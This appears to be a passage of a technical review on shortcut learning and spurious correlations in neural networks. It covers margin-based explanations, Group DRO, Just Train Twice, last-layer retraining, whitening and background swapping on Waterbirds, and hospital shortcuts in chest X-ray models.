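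The other experiment inserted actors' names into 5 percent of a set of film reviews, Morgan Freeman mostly into positive ones and Adam Sandler mostly into negative ones. With λ = 100, accuracy on reviews with a misleading name rose from 57 to 67 percent, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 76 to 72 percent. With λ = 10, overall test accuracy was 74.5 percent, compared with 73.9 percent for ERM, but the names kept most of their influence. Choosing λ therefore requires some idea of how often misleading names will occur.

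Someone also has to supply suitable environments. Grunenwald and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dranker, He and Belinkov, who applied IRM to judging how two sentences are related. IRM brought little benefit when the environments were the natural genres of the text. It did better when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a particular bias was, which required them to identify the bias first.

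## Shortcuts that are learned although the true feature would suffice

In Colored MNIST, label noise made color useful for predicting the label, but in many real tasks the true feature is enough. One common task is to predict whether a person is blond from the celebrity photographs in the CelebA dataset. The person's hair determines the answer, and gender adds no further information. Networks trained with ERM still use gender as a shortcut, because most blond people in the dataset are women. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured a worst-group accuracy of 72.8 percent on this task with carefully tuned ERM, and 57.5 percent when the tuning did not use gender labels.

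An early explanation was simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to fit simple patterns before complicated ones. In 2020 Shah, Tamuly and colleagues proved that, when a linear and a nonlinear feature compete, a network learns the linear one in its first pass through the data. Puli and colleagues object that this describes only the start of training. It does not explain why the network fails to learn a more predictive feature later, or why it would prefer one linear feature to another.

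### The geometric skew

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, defined a class of "easy-to-learn" tasks to find out why models still learn shortcuts when the obvious causes are absent. In these tasks, a linear rule can predict every label from the true feature, whose distribution never changes, so a model could ignore the shortcut without losing accuracy. The shortcut takes only two values in training, agrees with the label only some of the time, and is otherwise unrelated to the true feature.

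The explanation depends on the margin. With labels of +1 and −1, a linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the sum. The margin of an example is this sum times the label, so it is positive when the prediction is correct and grows with confidence. The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest weights, measured by their sum of squares, that give every training example a margin of at least 1. If a linear rule can separate the classes, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss moves toward this classifier, up to a scaling factor.

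Let x be the true feature, which always has the sign of the label, and let z be a shortcut equal to +1 or −1 that agrees with the label in majority examples but not in minority examples. If x is also always +1 or −1, the maximum-margin classifier gives x a weight of 1 and z a weight of 0. Any weight on z would lower the margin of the minority examples, and the weight on x would have to rise to compensate.

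Now suppose x varies in strength. The weakest majority example has an x of size 0.5 and the weakest minority example an x of size 2. A classifier that uses x alone needs a weight of 2 to give every example a margin of at least 1, so its sum of squares is 4. Weights of 0.8 on x and 0.6 on z meet the same requirement with a sum of squares of 1. The maximum-margin classifier therefore uses the shortcut. It makes no mistakes in training but misclassifies a new minority example with an x of size 0.5, whose margin is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

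This difference between the groups tends to arise whenever the minority is small. Nagarajan and colleagues found on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, that a classifier restricted to the true features needs larger weights as the number of training examples grows. They offer no proof, but suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, hard examples. Fitting the few minority examples through the true feature is then cheap, and fitting everyone that way is expensive. They call this gap the geometric skew. Let κ be the length of the weights needed for the minority alone, divided by the length needed for all examples. For a shortcut of size 1, the informal version of their theorem bounds its weight v by

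1 − 2√κ ≤ v ≤ 1/κ − 1

With κ = 0.04, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.6. With κ = 0.9, there is little skew and the weight is at most 0.11.

Nagarajan and colleagues found a similar result outside image recognition, using data on obesity and daily habits. A linear classifier trained on the original data made no test errors and gave almost no weight to whether a person used public transport. They then drew a training set in which this feature agreed with the obesity label for 581 people and disagreed for 10. A maximum-margin classifier trained on this set was right for 99.5 percent of test cases where the feature agreed with the label, but only 57.2 percent where it disagreed.

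A model can put positive weight on the shortcut and still predict well, and Puli and colleagues give an example in which test accuracy stays at 100 percent. They also note that the theory of Nagarajan and colleagues concerns models with more parameters than training examples. In their own linear task, the model has fewer parameters than training examples and still predicts badly. One input equals the label, a second equals the shortcut times 10, and 298 more are pure noise. The shortcut agrees with the label in 90 percent of the 1,000 training examples and 10 percent of the test examples. Logistic regression, a linear model trained with cross-entropy, fitted the training set perfectly but scored below 40 percent on the test set.

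Because the shortcut input is large, a small weight on it is enough to classify the majority. The model can then use the noise inputs to memorize the roughly 100 exceptions. Puli and colleagues prove that this combination can have smaller weights than any rule that depends mainly on the true feature, even when there are fewer inputs than examples. In the experiment, accuracy on new minority examples was about 30 percent, because memorized noise does not help classify them.

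### The statistical skew

Even in data with no geometric skew, a model can rely on the shortcut because training stops too early. Suppose x and z each take only the values +1 and −1. The maximum-margin classifier ignores z, but gradient descent starts by giving it weight. At the beginning, all examples have about the same loss and influence the weights equally. If z agrees with the label in a fraction a of the examples, those examples increase its weight and the rest decrease it, so the net change is proportional to a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1.

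Later steps correct this very slowly, because the loss and gradient on every example shrink as the model becomes confident. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the shortcut's contribution to the output, relative to the true feature's, falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time. This ratio is larger when the correlation is stronger, and zero when a = 0.5.

In the simple case with the exponential loss, which behaves much like cross-entropy, the weight on z settles near ½ ln(a/(1 − a)), while the weight on x keeps growing like ln t. For a = 0.9, the ratio of z's weight to x's is about 0.17 at t = 1,000, 0.08 at a million and 0.04 at a trillion, so halving the ratio requires roughly squaring the training time.

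Nagarajan and colleagues used duplicated images to separate this statistical skew from the geometric one. They took 30,000 MNIST digits and made two copies of each, one with a spurious signal that agreed with the label and one with a signal that disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new constraints on the margin, so the maximum-margin classifier stays the same. Nevertheless, a network trained on the duplicated data depended more on the signal than one trained on the balanced data. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, even the network trained on balanced data was somewhat sensitive to the spurious signal, so the two skews do not fully explain why deep networks rely on such signals.

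### Which feature comes first

The factor 2a − 1 returns in a condition for when a network learns the shortcut before the true feature. According to Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, this happens when

(spurious strength) × (2a − 1) > (core strength)

where the core feature is the true one. A linear model shows what "strength" can mean. Let one input equal the label and let the other be a shortcut of size B, with both weights starting at zero. If the first small step gives the true input a weight of h, it gives the shortcut a weight of hB(2a − 1). The margin is then h(1 + B²(2a − 1)) for majority examples and h(1 − B²(2a − 1)) for minority examples. The minority margin is negative when B²(2a − 1) exceeds 1, so here B² is the spurious strength and 1 the core strength.

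If the shortcut has a strength of 1.5 and the true feature has a strength of 1, the condition becomes 2a − 1 > 2/3, or a > 0.83. The first step gives minority examples a margin of −0.2h at a = 0.9 and +0.1h at a = 0.8. A shortcut with a strength of 10 meets the condition if it agrees with the label in more than 55 percent of examples. A shortcut no stronger than the true feature never meets it, even if it always agrees with the label.

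Fazla and Hashemi prove that under this condition, for an initial period of training, the expected loss is lower than a coin flip's on every majority example and higher on every minority example. The proof uses the neural tangent kernel, an approximation in which a very wide network behaves like a model that is linear in its parameters. The proof covers only early training, not what the network relies on in the end. They treat the two strengths as unknown, so nobody can compute the threshold for a set of photographs in advance. In their experiment on Waterbirds, where the task is to tell land birds from water birds and the background is the shortcut, the network's response to backgrounds alone settled much sooner than its response to birds alone.

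Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, propose an "availability" score that measures something close to strength. The score is higher when a labeling of the data better matches the patterns that the network learns fastest. On small MNIST images with a patch in one corner, the patch's score rose as its side grew from 1 to 7 pixels. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the shortcut labels scored higher than the true ones. Lim and colleagues identified those shortcut labels by inspecting a trained network's predictions, so the score applies only to shortcuts that are already known.

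### A shortcut that delays XOR

A linear model learns both the true feature and the shortcut from the first step. When the true feature requires a nonlinear computation, the shortcut can also make it harder to learn. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves this for a small neural network.

Each input in this setting is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, a function known as exclusive-or (XOR). The first two numbers together always determine the label, but neither alone correlates with it. The third number, the shortcut, equals the label in most examples, and the rest are noise. The network has two layers and uses ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the gradient on small random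 batches, trains both layers on fresh examples at every step.

Glasgow proved earlier that, without the shortcut, such a network learns XOR from a number of examples roughly proportional to d, ignoring powers of log d. With a nearly perfect shortcut and a number of examples of the same order, accuracy tends to 100 percent on majority examples and to 0 percent on minority examples as d grows.

The proof follows training through three phases:

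1. In a very short first phase, the two layers align so that every unit pushes the output in the direction of the shortcut.
2. The shortcut's weights then grow exponentially. The XOR weights grow at a similar percentage rate, but the extra push they receive at each step is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase the network's guesses follow the shortcut alone.
3. During the rest of training, which is most of it, the majority examples already have large margins. Their gradients are therefore tiny, and the minority examples are too rare to supply the missing signal. The growth of the XOR weights slows exponentially as the shortcut's margin rises.

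The usual sample size no longer suffices because, in the third phase, the network stops learning about XOR from most examples once it can classify them confidently using the shortcut.

The theorem requires the share of minority examples to shrink toward zero faster than 1/log d. In simulations with larger fixed shares, LaBonte and Muthukumar found that the shortcut's weights first grew and then shrank, and that some units learned XOR after all. The network eventually classified both groups correctly, but it kept other units that still responded to the shortcut. For a simplified model of a single unit, they derive the rate at which the XOR weight grows once the shortcut has settled. If q is the minority share, the rate is

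2q(1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/q)

This is 0.40 for a minority of 10 percent, 0.09 for 1 percent and 0.014 for 0.1 percent. In this model, a rarer minority delays the learning of XOR but never prevents it.

### The choice of optimizer

If the order of learning matters, an optimizer that changes the order should change the reliance on shortcuts. Muon, an optimizer introduced in 2024 and since used to train large language models such as DeepSeek-V4, changes this order. An update to a weight matrix can be split into directions, each with its own size. SGD takes large steps in the directions with a strong signal and small steps in the others, while Muon makes all the sizes approximately equal. In a two-layer linear network, SGD learns the strongest pattern first and then the weaker ones, while a simplified version of Muon learns all of them at the same speed.

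Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, show that whether optimizers without simplicity bias are safer when a shortcut is present depends on the data. Some earlier work had concluded that they are safer. The researchers lit one pixel in each MNIST training image, at a position that identified the digit, so that the pixel and the handwriting each predicted the label perfectly. During training, they tested a small network on images without the pixel and recorded its best accuracy. SGD did better than Muon when the pixel was faint and worse when it was intense.

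This fits the condition on strengths, since the pixel always agrees with the label, so a = 1 and only the strengths of the pixel and the handwriting matter. When the handwriting is the stronger signal, SGD learns it first and picks up the pixel later, but Muon learns both from the start. When the pixel is stronger, SGD learns the pixel first, and Muon's even pace helps it learn the handwriting. The comparison is limited in practice because finding the best moment in training requires test images without the shortcut. It also used only a small network, and Dragutinović and colleagues leave open what happens at larger scale.

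### Weight penalties and large models

The preference for small weights that causes the geometric skew is often an explicit part of training, in the form of a penalty on squared weights called ridge regularization or weight decay. Suppose that an outcome equals an input X exactly, and that a second input Z has a correlation of 0.8 with X. Both inputs have variance 1. Least squares gives X a weight of 1 and Z a weight of 0. If the objective also contains 0.1 times the sum of squared weights, the best weights are 0.81 for X and 0.14 for Z. Splitting the weight between the two correlated inputs makes the predictions somewhat less accurate but reduces the sum of squared weights from 1 to 0.67.

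Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, worked out this effect for linear regression with many inputs. They measure reliance on the background by replacing the core part of an input and keeping the rest, for example by pasting a truck over the boat in a picture of a boat on blue water. If the output still correlates with the original label, the model is using the background. With more examples than inputs and no penalty on the weights, the expected reliance is zero, even if the labels are noisy. It rises as the penalty grows and falls again only when the penalty is strong enough to shrink all outputs. Given enough data, the penalty that minimizes ordinary test error lies in the range where reliance is still rising, so tuning the penalty on data like the training data results in some reliance on the background.

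Large models behave as if they had a ridge penalty even when the objective contains none. Bombari and Mondelli prove this for a model whose first layer is random and fixed and whose second layer has far more parameters than there are training examples. On new inputs, its predictions approach those of linear regression with a positive ridge penalty, whose size depends on the nonlinear function in the first layer. In their experiments, ordinary two-layer networks also still clearly relied on color in a version of colored MNIST when the penalty in the objective was close to zero.

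### Remedies that fit the mechanism

Several standard remedies reduce one skew but not the other. Showing the minority examples more often removes the statistical skew by balancing the early gradients, but it leaves the geometric skew because, as the duplicates showed, repetition does not change the maximum-margin classifier. Puli and colleagues note that giving minority examples a higher weight in the loss has the same limitation, whereas discarding majority examples can change the classifier but leaves a smaller dataset. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest weight decay against the statistical skew because it speeds up the approach to the maximum-margin classifier. If that classifier itself uses the shortcut, however, the model only reaches the wrong rule sooner. The penalties of IRMv1 and V-REx also help little here, because they nearly vanish once a network has fitted every label.

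A remedy for the geometric skew has to change the preference for large margins. Puli and colleagues propose losses that fall until the margin reaches a chosen value and rise beyond it, which pushes all margins toward that value. A model that relies on the shortcut has larger margins on the majority than on the minority, so pushing them to be equal discourages that reliance. In their linear task, with fewer inputs than examples, the only classifier with equal margins is the one that uses the true feature alone. One such loss, which Pezeshki and colleagues introduced for another reason in 2021, adds a multiple of the squared output to the cross-entropy. It raised worst-group accuracy on all three datasets in the comparison, including CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments and the shortcut is whether a comment mentions demographic groups.

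| Dataset | Tuned with shortcut labels: ERM → penalty | Tuned without them: ERM → penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 72.8% → 81.4% | 57.5% → 70.3% |
| Waterbirds | 70.8% → 80.5% | 69.1% → 78.7% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% → 69.9% | 60.7% → 67.8% |

These are averages of only two runs each, and the tuned ERM result on CelebA varied by 9 points. The choice of learning rate and weight decay also changed ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues think that large values of both keep the margins from growing, which has a similar effect to using their losses.

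Lim and colleagues dispute that margins are the whole cause. They prove that in linear networks, as the penalty on squared outputs becomes very strong, the decision boundary approaches that of a model trained with squared error. Such a model can still use the shortcut when examples vary within each group. In the regression example above, let X be the label and Z a shortcut that agrees with it 90 percent of the time, which gives the correlation of 0.8. If both inputs have added noise of variance 0.1, least squares without any penalty again gives weights of 0.81 and 0.14. The noisy true feature alone would misclassify about 1 example in 1,300, but the combined rule misclassifies about 1 in 200 minority examples.

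The two results are compatible. In Puli and colleagues' task, the true input equals the label exactly, so a linear rule can give every example the same margin. When the inputs are noisy, no linear rule can do this, and the shortcut helps even out the margins of most examples. Photographs of birds vary a lot within each species, so equalizing margins should reduce the reliance on backgrounds without removing it, as the table suggests.

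Early stopping can help or harm, depending on which feature the network learns first. When the shortcut is a faint pixel, stopping SGD early preserves a model that uses the handwriting, but when the shortcut is strong, it preserves a model that has learned little else. Some methods rely on the second case and treat a model's early mistakes as a list of probable minority examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that this list is unreliable if training stops before the model has come to rely on the shortcut. When the true feature is stronger than the shortcut, the early mistakes may just be the hard examples.

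## Training on rare combinations of bird and background

Waterbirds is an image dataset in which the background is a shortcut of known strength for predicting the type of bird. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it to test a training objective that protects accuracy on rare combinations of label and spurious feature. They cut birds out of photographs that came with an outline of each bird and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, are labeled "waterbird", and all other species are labeled "landbird". The water backgrounds show oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95 percent of the birds of each type are on the matching background.

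Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, measured how well an ERM network classifies new images from each of the four groups:

| Group | Training images | ERM test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 96.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 72.6% |

The average accuracy is 97.3 percent when each group is weighted by its size in the training data. A rule that used only the background would score 95 percent on this measure while misclassifying every bird in the two rare groups. Worst-group accuracy reveals this failure, but it varies a lot with tuning. Sagawa and colleagues trained an ERM network until it fitted every training image. It also averaged 97.3 percent, but its worst-group accuracy was only 60.0 percent.

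The validation set, which researchers use to choose settings, splits each bird type evenly between the two backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues warn that in a typical application the validation set would be as skewed as the training data, which would make tuning for the rare groups harder and noisier.

### Minimizing the loss of the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the group on which the model does worst. Writing L_g(θ) for the average training loss in group g of a network with parameters θ, the problem is

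minimize over θ the maximum over g of L_g(θ)

On Colored MNIST, minimizing the error in the worst environment still produced a predictor that relied on color. Grouping the bird images by label and background avoids this problem, because a rule that follows the background is wrong for every image in two of the four groups and so has a very high worst-group loss. This method requires someone to identify the background as the shortcut and record it for every training image. The network does not need this information at test time.

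To train with this objective, Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight q_g. The weights are never negative and sum to 1, and the problem becomes

minimize over θ the maximum over q of Σ_g q_g · L_g(θ)

This has the same solution, since the maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. Each training step draws an example from some group g and makes two updates:

1. q_g ← q_g · exp(η_q · loss), after which all the weights are divided by their sum
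2. θ ← θ − η_θ · q_g · ∇loss

The constants η_q and η_θ are step sizes. With η_q = 0.1, a loss of 2 multiplies a group's weight by 1.22 and a loss of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.01. If two groups started with equal weights and kept these losses for ten updates each, the group with the higher loss would end up with 87 percent of their combined weight. An earlier algorithm picked only the worst group at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings.

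A simpler alternative is to fix each group's weight in advance, in inverse proportion to its size. On Waterbirds, this reweighting reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0 percent, against 91.4 for Group DRO. On MultiNLI, where negation words are the shortcut, it reached 64.8 percent, against 66.4 for ERM and 77.7 for Group DRO. Some groups are harder to fit than others, so equal weights do not lead to equal losses. For convex losses, some set of fixed weights would give the Group DRO solution, but finding those weights requires solving the Group DRO problem, and for neural networks they may not exist.

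### Networks that fit every training example

Group DRO reached these accuracies only with changes to the standard training settings. With standard settings, a large network classifies every training image correctly, and its training loss is close to zero in all four groups. It therefore nearly minimizes both the average loss and the worst-group loss, so the choice of objective hardly matters. On CelebA, ERM and Group DRO both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1 percent with these settings.

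Reweighting has the same problem because, as noted earlier, it does not change the maximum-margin classifier. The exponential loss shows why. An example with margin m and weight w contributes

w · exp(−m) = exp(−(m − ln w))

so a weight of w has the same effect as demanding an extra margin of ln w. To count as much in total as the 3,498 landbirds on land, each of the 56 waterbirds on land needs about 62 times the weight, which amounts to an extra margin of 4.1. This makes a difference early in training. But once a linear classifier separates the classes, gradient descent increases all the margins without limit, and a fixed 4.1 becomes negligible.

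Sagawa and colleagues' remedy was to keep the network from fitting all of its training data. They either raised the penalty on squared weights from 0.0001 to 1 or stopped training after one epoch, a single pass through the data. The table gives worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Settings | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
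| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |

Regularization alone made ERM much worse on the rare groups. When a network cannot fit every image, ERM fits these groups poorly because they contribute little to the average loss, whereas Group DRO has to fit them.

Even with the strong penalty, Group DRO was 15.4 points less accurate on test images than on training images in the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to the loss of each group, where n_g is the group's size. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the landbirds on land, so training gives the small group more weight. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6 to 90.5 percent, while average accuracy fell from 96.6 to 93.7 percent.

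In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of model size. They passed the Waterbirds images through a fixed network and trained reweighted linear classifiers on between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of its outputs. A classifier using 90 combinations had the lowest worst-group error, 26.6 percent. Among the classifiers large enough to fit every training image, the lowest was 42.4 percent, although average error fell with size. On CelebA, worst-group error rose from 25.6 percent for the smallest network to more than 60 percent for the largest. Without reweighting, models of every size did badly on the rare groups.

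They explain this by comparing how many images a model has to memorize. A large model that relies on the background must memorize the 240 images in which bird and background conflict, while one that relies on the bird must memorize every image in which the bird is hard to recognize. If 10 percent of the training images were hard to recognize in this way, that would be about 480. In the linear model that Sagawa and colleagues analyze, memorizing more examples requires larger weights, so the maximum-margin classifier favors the background. They prove that this classifier's worst-group error can be at least two thirds when there are enough noise inputs for memorization. In the same setting, a reweighted model without noise inputs has a worst-group error below one quarter.

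Discarding images from the large groups changes this comparison, because the network has fewer hard birds to memorize. Keeping 56 images from each group leaves 224 images, less than 5 percent of Waterbirds. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced subset had a worst-group error of 15.1 percent, 10 percentage points lower than the best small network trained on all the data with reweighting. Their average errors were almost the same.

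### Using fewer group labels

Balancing the groups and Group DRO both require a background label for every training image. Just Train Twice (JTT) uses the mistakes of an ERM network instead. It has two stages:

1. Train a network with ERM for a limited number of epochs and collect the training images that it misclassifies in a set E.
2. Train a new network to minimize λ · Σ loss over the images in E + Σ loss over all other images, with λ above 1.

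On Waterbirds, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6 to 86.7 percent. It worked well when the first network trained for 40 to 60 epochs and less well outside that range. This fits the previous section's warning that a network's early mistakes identify the minority examples only at the right point in training.

The set E contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, a group that made up 19 percent of E but only 1.2 percent of the training set. The proportions Liu and colleagues report imply that about half of the images in E were waterbirds on water, for which the background is a correct clue. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first network misclassified these because waterbirds of any kind are only 23 percent of the training images. When they removed the waterbirds on water from E, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7 percent. When they instead replaced every image in E with a random one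 from the same group, it stayed at 86.0 percent. JTT's success therefore depends on the mix of groups in E much more than on the particular images, and some of its gain comes from correcting the shortage of waterbirds.

JTT still needs group labels for the validation images, so someone must know what the shortcut is. When Liu and colleagues chose its settings by average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy was only 62.5 percent. Labeling 119 validation images was enough to raise it to 86.9 percent, but with half as many it dropped to 76.0 percent.

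Fazla and Hashemi select a balanced subset without group labels. They train one network to rely more on the shortcut by giving more weight to images with a low loss, then train a second network on what the first fails to predict. They use the two networks' losses to give each image separate difficulty scores for its background and its bird. A model trained with ERM on a tenth of Waterbirds, chosen with these scores, had a worst-group accuracy 11.33 points higher than one trained with ERM on the full training set.

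### Retraining only the last layer

The methods above change how the whole network is trained. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) keep the ERM network and replace only its last layer, a linear classifier that turns the encoder's output into a prediction. They fit the new layer with logistic regression on validation images, using equal numbers from each group. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights can set the weights on irrelevant features to zero. They do this for ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

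Kirichenko and colleagues compare the method, which they call deep feature reweighting, with earlier results on Waterbirds:

| Method | Use of group labels | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 98.1% | 74.9% |
| JTT | Tuning | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| ERM on a balanced subset | Choosing training images, tuning | Not reported | 89.1% |
| Group DRO | Training, tuning | 93.5% | 91.4% |
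| Last-layer retraining | Fitting the last layer, tuning | 94.2% | 92.9% |

Last-layer retraining scored slightly lower than Group DRO on CelebA (88.3 against 88.9 percent) and further behind on MultiNLI (74.7 against 77.7 percent). The comparison with JTT is not quite fair, because JTT uses the labeled validation images only to choose settings. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has such labels should also train on them.

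JTT, Group DRO and last-layer retraining all lower average accuracy by about 4 to 5 points. Some loss is expected, because the background helps predict the type of bird as long as the groups keep their training proportions.

### Has the network already learned the bird?

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that ERM networks learn to recognize the birds but that the last layer gives too much weight to the background. To test this, they trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds and measured worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images and on birds against a plain gray background.

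| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on gray |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on gray only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any birds on the wrong background recognized about 94 percent of the birds when the background was removed. This limits what we can conclude from simplicity bias, because a network may represent a complicated feature without using it in its predictions.

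The networks in this test had first been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and may have acquired their bird features there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture below. When the digit always agreed with the label, worst-group accuracy was zero. A new linear classifier could still classify the lower half accurately if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit disagreed with the label in as little as 1 percent of the training data, the new classifier could identify the photographs accurately too.

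Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, examined the hard case, in which the correlation is perfect and the true feature is a photograph. In the training images, one digit always accompanied an automobile or a cat, and another always accompanied a truck or a dog. Accuracy was 49 percent on test images with every combination. Retraining the last layer raised it to 68 percent, compared with 88 percent for a network trained on the photographs alone. Before retraining, the network already distinguished vehicles from animals with 97 percent accuracy. The digit narrowed the choice in training to one vehicle and one animal, so the network never had to distinguish an automobile from a truck. As a result, the encoder retained too little information for a new last layer to do so reliably.

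Networks trained on ImageNet also tend to classify by texture where people would use shape. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of one such network on images with altered textures, the share of decisions that followed shape rose from 21 to 34 percent, compared with 81 percent when the whole network is trained on those images. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

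These results are compatible if an encoder learns a true feature whenever something in its training requires it. On Waterbirds, the 240 exceptions and the earlier training on ImageNet both require the encoder to learn the true feature. Nothing in Du's images required this, and changing the last layer cannot restore information that the encoder has lost.

### Whitening the representation

If the last layer causes the problem, fitting it differently might help even without a balanced dataset. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to the scale of the features. Suppose the background varies along a direction of the representation with variance 100, and the bird along one with variance 1. To have the same effect on the output, the background needs a weight of 0.1 and the bird a weight of 1.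 The squared weights are 0.01 and 1, so training that favors small squared weights is biased toward using the background.

Whitening removes this advantage by centering the representation, then rotating and rescaling it so that every direction has variance 1 and no two are correlated. On Waterbirds, this raised a linear classifier's worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points without using group labels for fitting or tuning. The encoder was the same in both cases, so the gain came entirely from the last layer. Scaling each feature separately, which leaves the correlations in place, scored 23.6 points lower than whitening. Whitening also improved last-layer retraining on Waterbirds.

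Holstege and colleagues show that, for a linear model on centered data, whitening with a ridge penalty is equivalent to the penalty on squared outputs that Pezeshki and colleagues introduced in 2021. They also derive the limiting weights for an artificial task in which the shortcut agrees with the label 90 percent of the time. With little noise in either feature, the true feature contributes about 0.97 to the output and the shortcut about 0.02, regardless of the shortcut's original scale.

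Whitening helps only when the shortcut has a large variance. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, and Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a simple feature there and may even be needed for the task. They also adjust the estimated variances before rescaling, because whitening can amplify noise when the representation has about as many dimensions as training examples.

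### Swapping the backgrounds

Reweighting, JTT and last-layer retraining all need at least a few images in which bird and background conflict. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, create such images. They mark which patches belong to the bird in 287 images and train a small network to mark the rest. They cut out each bird, fill the hole with a generative model, and paste birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds during training. The quality of the filling matters little, since even scrambled pixels often work well.

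They also reran several earlier methods under common conditions, with and without the two rare groups. To avoid using information about the background, they decided when to stop training by ordinary validation accuracy. Worst-group accuracies were:

| Method | With rare groups | Without rare groups |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
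| Background swapping | Above 92.7% | 92.2% |

Group DRO scored 9 points lower than in the original study, which suggests that much of its advantage depended on tuning for the worst group. The last-layer retraining result does not contradict Kirichenko and colleagues. They also trained their network only on images with matching backgrounds, but they fitted the new layer on images from all four groups. If every available image has a matching background, the data provide no basis for weighting the bird over the background.

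Large pretrained models also relied on the shortcut. Roder and Schweighofer used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to classify the birds without further training, and its worst-group accuracy was 31.5 percent. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL reached 70.6 percent, even with instructions in its prompt to ignore the background.

Waterbirds is an unusually favorable test for background swapping, because its makers produced the images by the same cutting and pasting. Roder and Schweighofer also report gains on other datasets, including one made with an image generator, but the method works only if the shortcut occupies a separate part of the image. In CelebA, the shortcut is the person's gender, which would still be visible against a new background.

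## Chest X-rays and the removal of hospital and scanner traces

The scanner, its settings and the software that compresses the file can affect every pixel of a chest X-ray, so background swapping cannot remove the trace of the hospital. The trace becomes a shortcut when disease is more common at some hospitals than at others.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied 112,120 of them, Mount Sinai Hospital 42,396 and a network in Indiana 3,807. The share labeled as pneumonia was 34.2 percent at Mount Sinai, 1.2 percent at NIH and 1.0 percent in Indiana.

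They trained the same type of network on images from NIH, from Mount Sinai and from both. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC) on new images. AUC is the probability that a random image with pneumonia scores higher than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
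| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on their pooled images but a much lower one within either hospital. The pooled AUC also counts pairs of images from different hospitals, and a network can rank most of these correctly by recognizing the hospital. Zech and colleagues calculated that a rule that ignores the image and ranks patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate has an AUC of 0.861. At the rates above, about 92 percent of the pooled images with pneumonia come from Mount Sinai, and about 80 percent of those without it come from NIH. Because the rule assigns only two values, its AUC is the average of these two shares.

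The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana therefore comes largely from an inflated internal score. The network did about as well in Indiana as within Mount Sinai and better than the networks trained at a single hospital. These estimates are imprecise because the Indiana images include only 39 cases of pneumonia.

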